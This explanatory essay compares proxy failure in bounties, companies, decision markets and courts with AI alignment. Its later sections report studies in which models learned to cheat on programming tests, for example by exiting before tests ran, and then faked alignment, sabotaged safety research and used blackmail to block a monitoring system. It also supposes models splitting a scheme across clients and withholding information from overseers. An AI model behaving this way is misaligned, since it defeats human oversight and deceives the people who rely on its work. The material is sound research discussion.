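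### Rats, fish and companies

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi offered a cent for every rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon seen in the city, and some residents began breeding rats. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this case to introduce *proxy failure*, their term for a measure drifting away from the goal it stands for. They argue that the pressure toward proxy failure arises when scoring well has consequences for whoever the measure covers and there are also ways to raise the score that don't serve the goal.

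A metric can stop tracking what it is meant to measure without anyone intending it. Females of some fish species prefer redder males, whose pigment is supposed to indicate good health, and some males have evolved the ability to make a different red pigment, possibly one that is easier to produce. Similarly, if a region renewed the contracts of whichever nursing homes received the fewest complaints, homes whose residents were too frail to complain would survive, even if no manager had tried to silence anyone.

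The comparison across fields is better at explaining why proxies fail than at predicting how often they will. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure. Biologists also disagree about how common misleading signals are in nature.

According to the same work, proxy failure is limited when something selects against whoever uses a bad proxy. A company that pays its staff for the wrong things loses money and may go bankrupt. A regional government seldom faces such selection. Residents it harms can leave, but the income metric may improve when the poorer ones do.

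Some people compare companies to misaligned AI systems, since both pursue a number that omits much of what people value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* also calls Google an artificial agent, but distinguishes the company from its software. When Google's software put a racist label on photos of Black people, the company, unlike the software, had reasons to care. Its employees and shareholders had ethical views, and the mistake could drive away customers and advertisers.

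Employees and a reputation can be weak restraints on a company. DuPont had both and kept releasing PFOA. Competition doesn't solve this problem either, because it puts a company at a disadvantage when its internal targets reduce its profits, but not when it profits by harming outsiders. The comparison with AI is therefore useful for predicting which values a company will neglect. It is a poor guide to remedies, because people inside a company can refuse orders, keep records and testify.

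### Many proposers and readable laws

Unlike a trained model, which can take a series of actions that serve one plan, a decision market has no plan, and its proposers often want opposite things. For example, a hotel owner who depends on anglers will oppose a factory owner who wants looser discharge permits.

This protects the region less than it might seem, because the metric rewards all the proposers for the same things. If polluting the river is the cheapest way to raise incomes, ten proposers who have never met can each submit a plan that pollutes it a little more. However, the market has no one to arrange steps that are useful mainly in combination. For example, a strategist might first move protest permits to the port authority, then cut the hours of the court that hears appeals, and finally raise the permit fee.

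Coordinated AI systems could act as that strategist. If one company's model drafts plans for 40 clients, it could divide a scheme among them so that no single proposal looks alarming. Copies of the model might not need to communicate, since copies that reason alike may arrive at plans that fit together. This is possible but undocumented, and it is easy to guard against. Reviewers can record which system drafted each proposal and read that system's proposals as a group, even when the sponsors are unrelated.

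Laws are also easier to inspect and correct than trained models. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a statute. A court can strike out one clause of a law and leave the rest in force, whereas correcting one behavior in a model may alter others. Because the region adopts policies one at a time, it can also stop after the third if the first two went badly.

Readability helps only if somebody can keep up with the reading. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* borrows a distinction from economics between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A reviewer who can't follow a 300-page plan has only formal authority. Interactions between laws make review harder, since 200 laws contain 19,900 pairs that might combine badly. A region that adopts hundreds of long AI-written plans loses much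 of the advantage that readability gives it over AI developers.

### People who respond to the metric

People change their behavior in response to a region's policies, whereas the tests in a programming exercise stay the same when a model tries to pass them. If the region pays poorer residents $20,000 each to move away, people from elsewhere may rent rooms for a month to claim the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

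*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that in any competitive social system, a measure becomes a target for the people competing, and that the measure has to be ready before the long-term results are known. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they can't wait to find out. A bet on income in two years has the same limitation.

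A decision market has one advantage here, because traders can predict how people will respond. If traders expect newcomers to claim the moving grants, the price falls before the region spends anything. But traders will ignore a response that doesn't affect the metric, such as residents giving up on protest.

Traders can also bet that representatives will correct a flaw, but an AI system's reward doesn't ordinarily allow such a bet. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* warns that a capable system that foresees a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent it. Hanson's later-definition veto instead rewards traders for revealing such a change, although the landlord who benefits from the flaw still has the same motive as the AI system to hide the flaw.

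### Judges and the people who hold rights

A penalty term subtracts the amount its formula gives, whereas a judge may want reappointment, prestige or a quiet life, and the government may control her budget. Research on penalty terms therefore can't show how a court will behave under pressure. The evidence on governments that pack or underfund their courts is a better guide. But a judge can also recognize a new way of gaming the metric that no formula covers, and explain to the public why it counts as gaming.

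Penalties and rights differ in purpose as well. An AI developer who finds that a smaller penalty produces better behavior can reduce it without wronging anyone. But the union organizer whom police might detain to protect five strikers has a claim of her own. She can sue, demand an apology or compensation, or in some cases waive her right. The region can't waive it for her just because a forecast looks better without it. AI research can't determine what the region owes her, though it can help the region find loopholes in the wording of her right.

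### When cheating spreads to other behavior

A model can also learn behavior that its training did not reward. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also began to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related result in which training on low-stakes cheating led to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to broader misbehavior.

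Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. They then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to expand its own role. Misbehavior in these situations increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

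Anthropic's most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other behavior. This also worked for Jose and Stastny, though they report that another replication in 2026, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

The researchers also tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed that view even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. The experiment covers one model and only four or five runs of each kind, but it is a reason not to judge a model by the views it expresses.

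None of this has a clear counterpart in a decision market. A law that loosens discharge permits has no motives that could lead to other misconduct, such as blackmail. The market can give people who game the metric more resources, since a $1 million payment to a successful proposer covers the fees for ten more attempts, but that is different from giving them a new goal. People who get away with one deception may become readier to try another, but experiments on language models can't settle whether they do. The region also shouldn't copy Anthropic's remedy by telling proposers that gaming is acceptable, because the remedy stopped the misbehavior from spreading but didn't stop the cheating itself.

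The finding could still matter to a region if AI systems write its proposals. Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever a forecaster predicts that its plan will pass. If plans that game the metric earn that reward, the reward is exploitable, like the faulty programming tests the researchers used in training. The model might then misbehave in ways unrelated to the metric, such as inventing evidence for reviewers. Proposers should therefore disclose what they rewarded a drafting model for as well as what they asked it to write. Reviewers should check the model's evidence independently, even if the model sincerely endorses the purpose of the rules.
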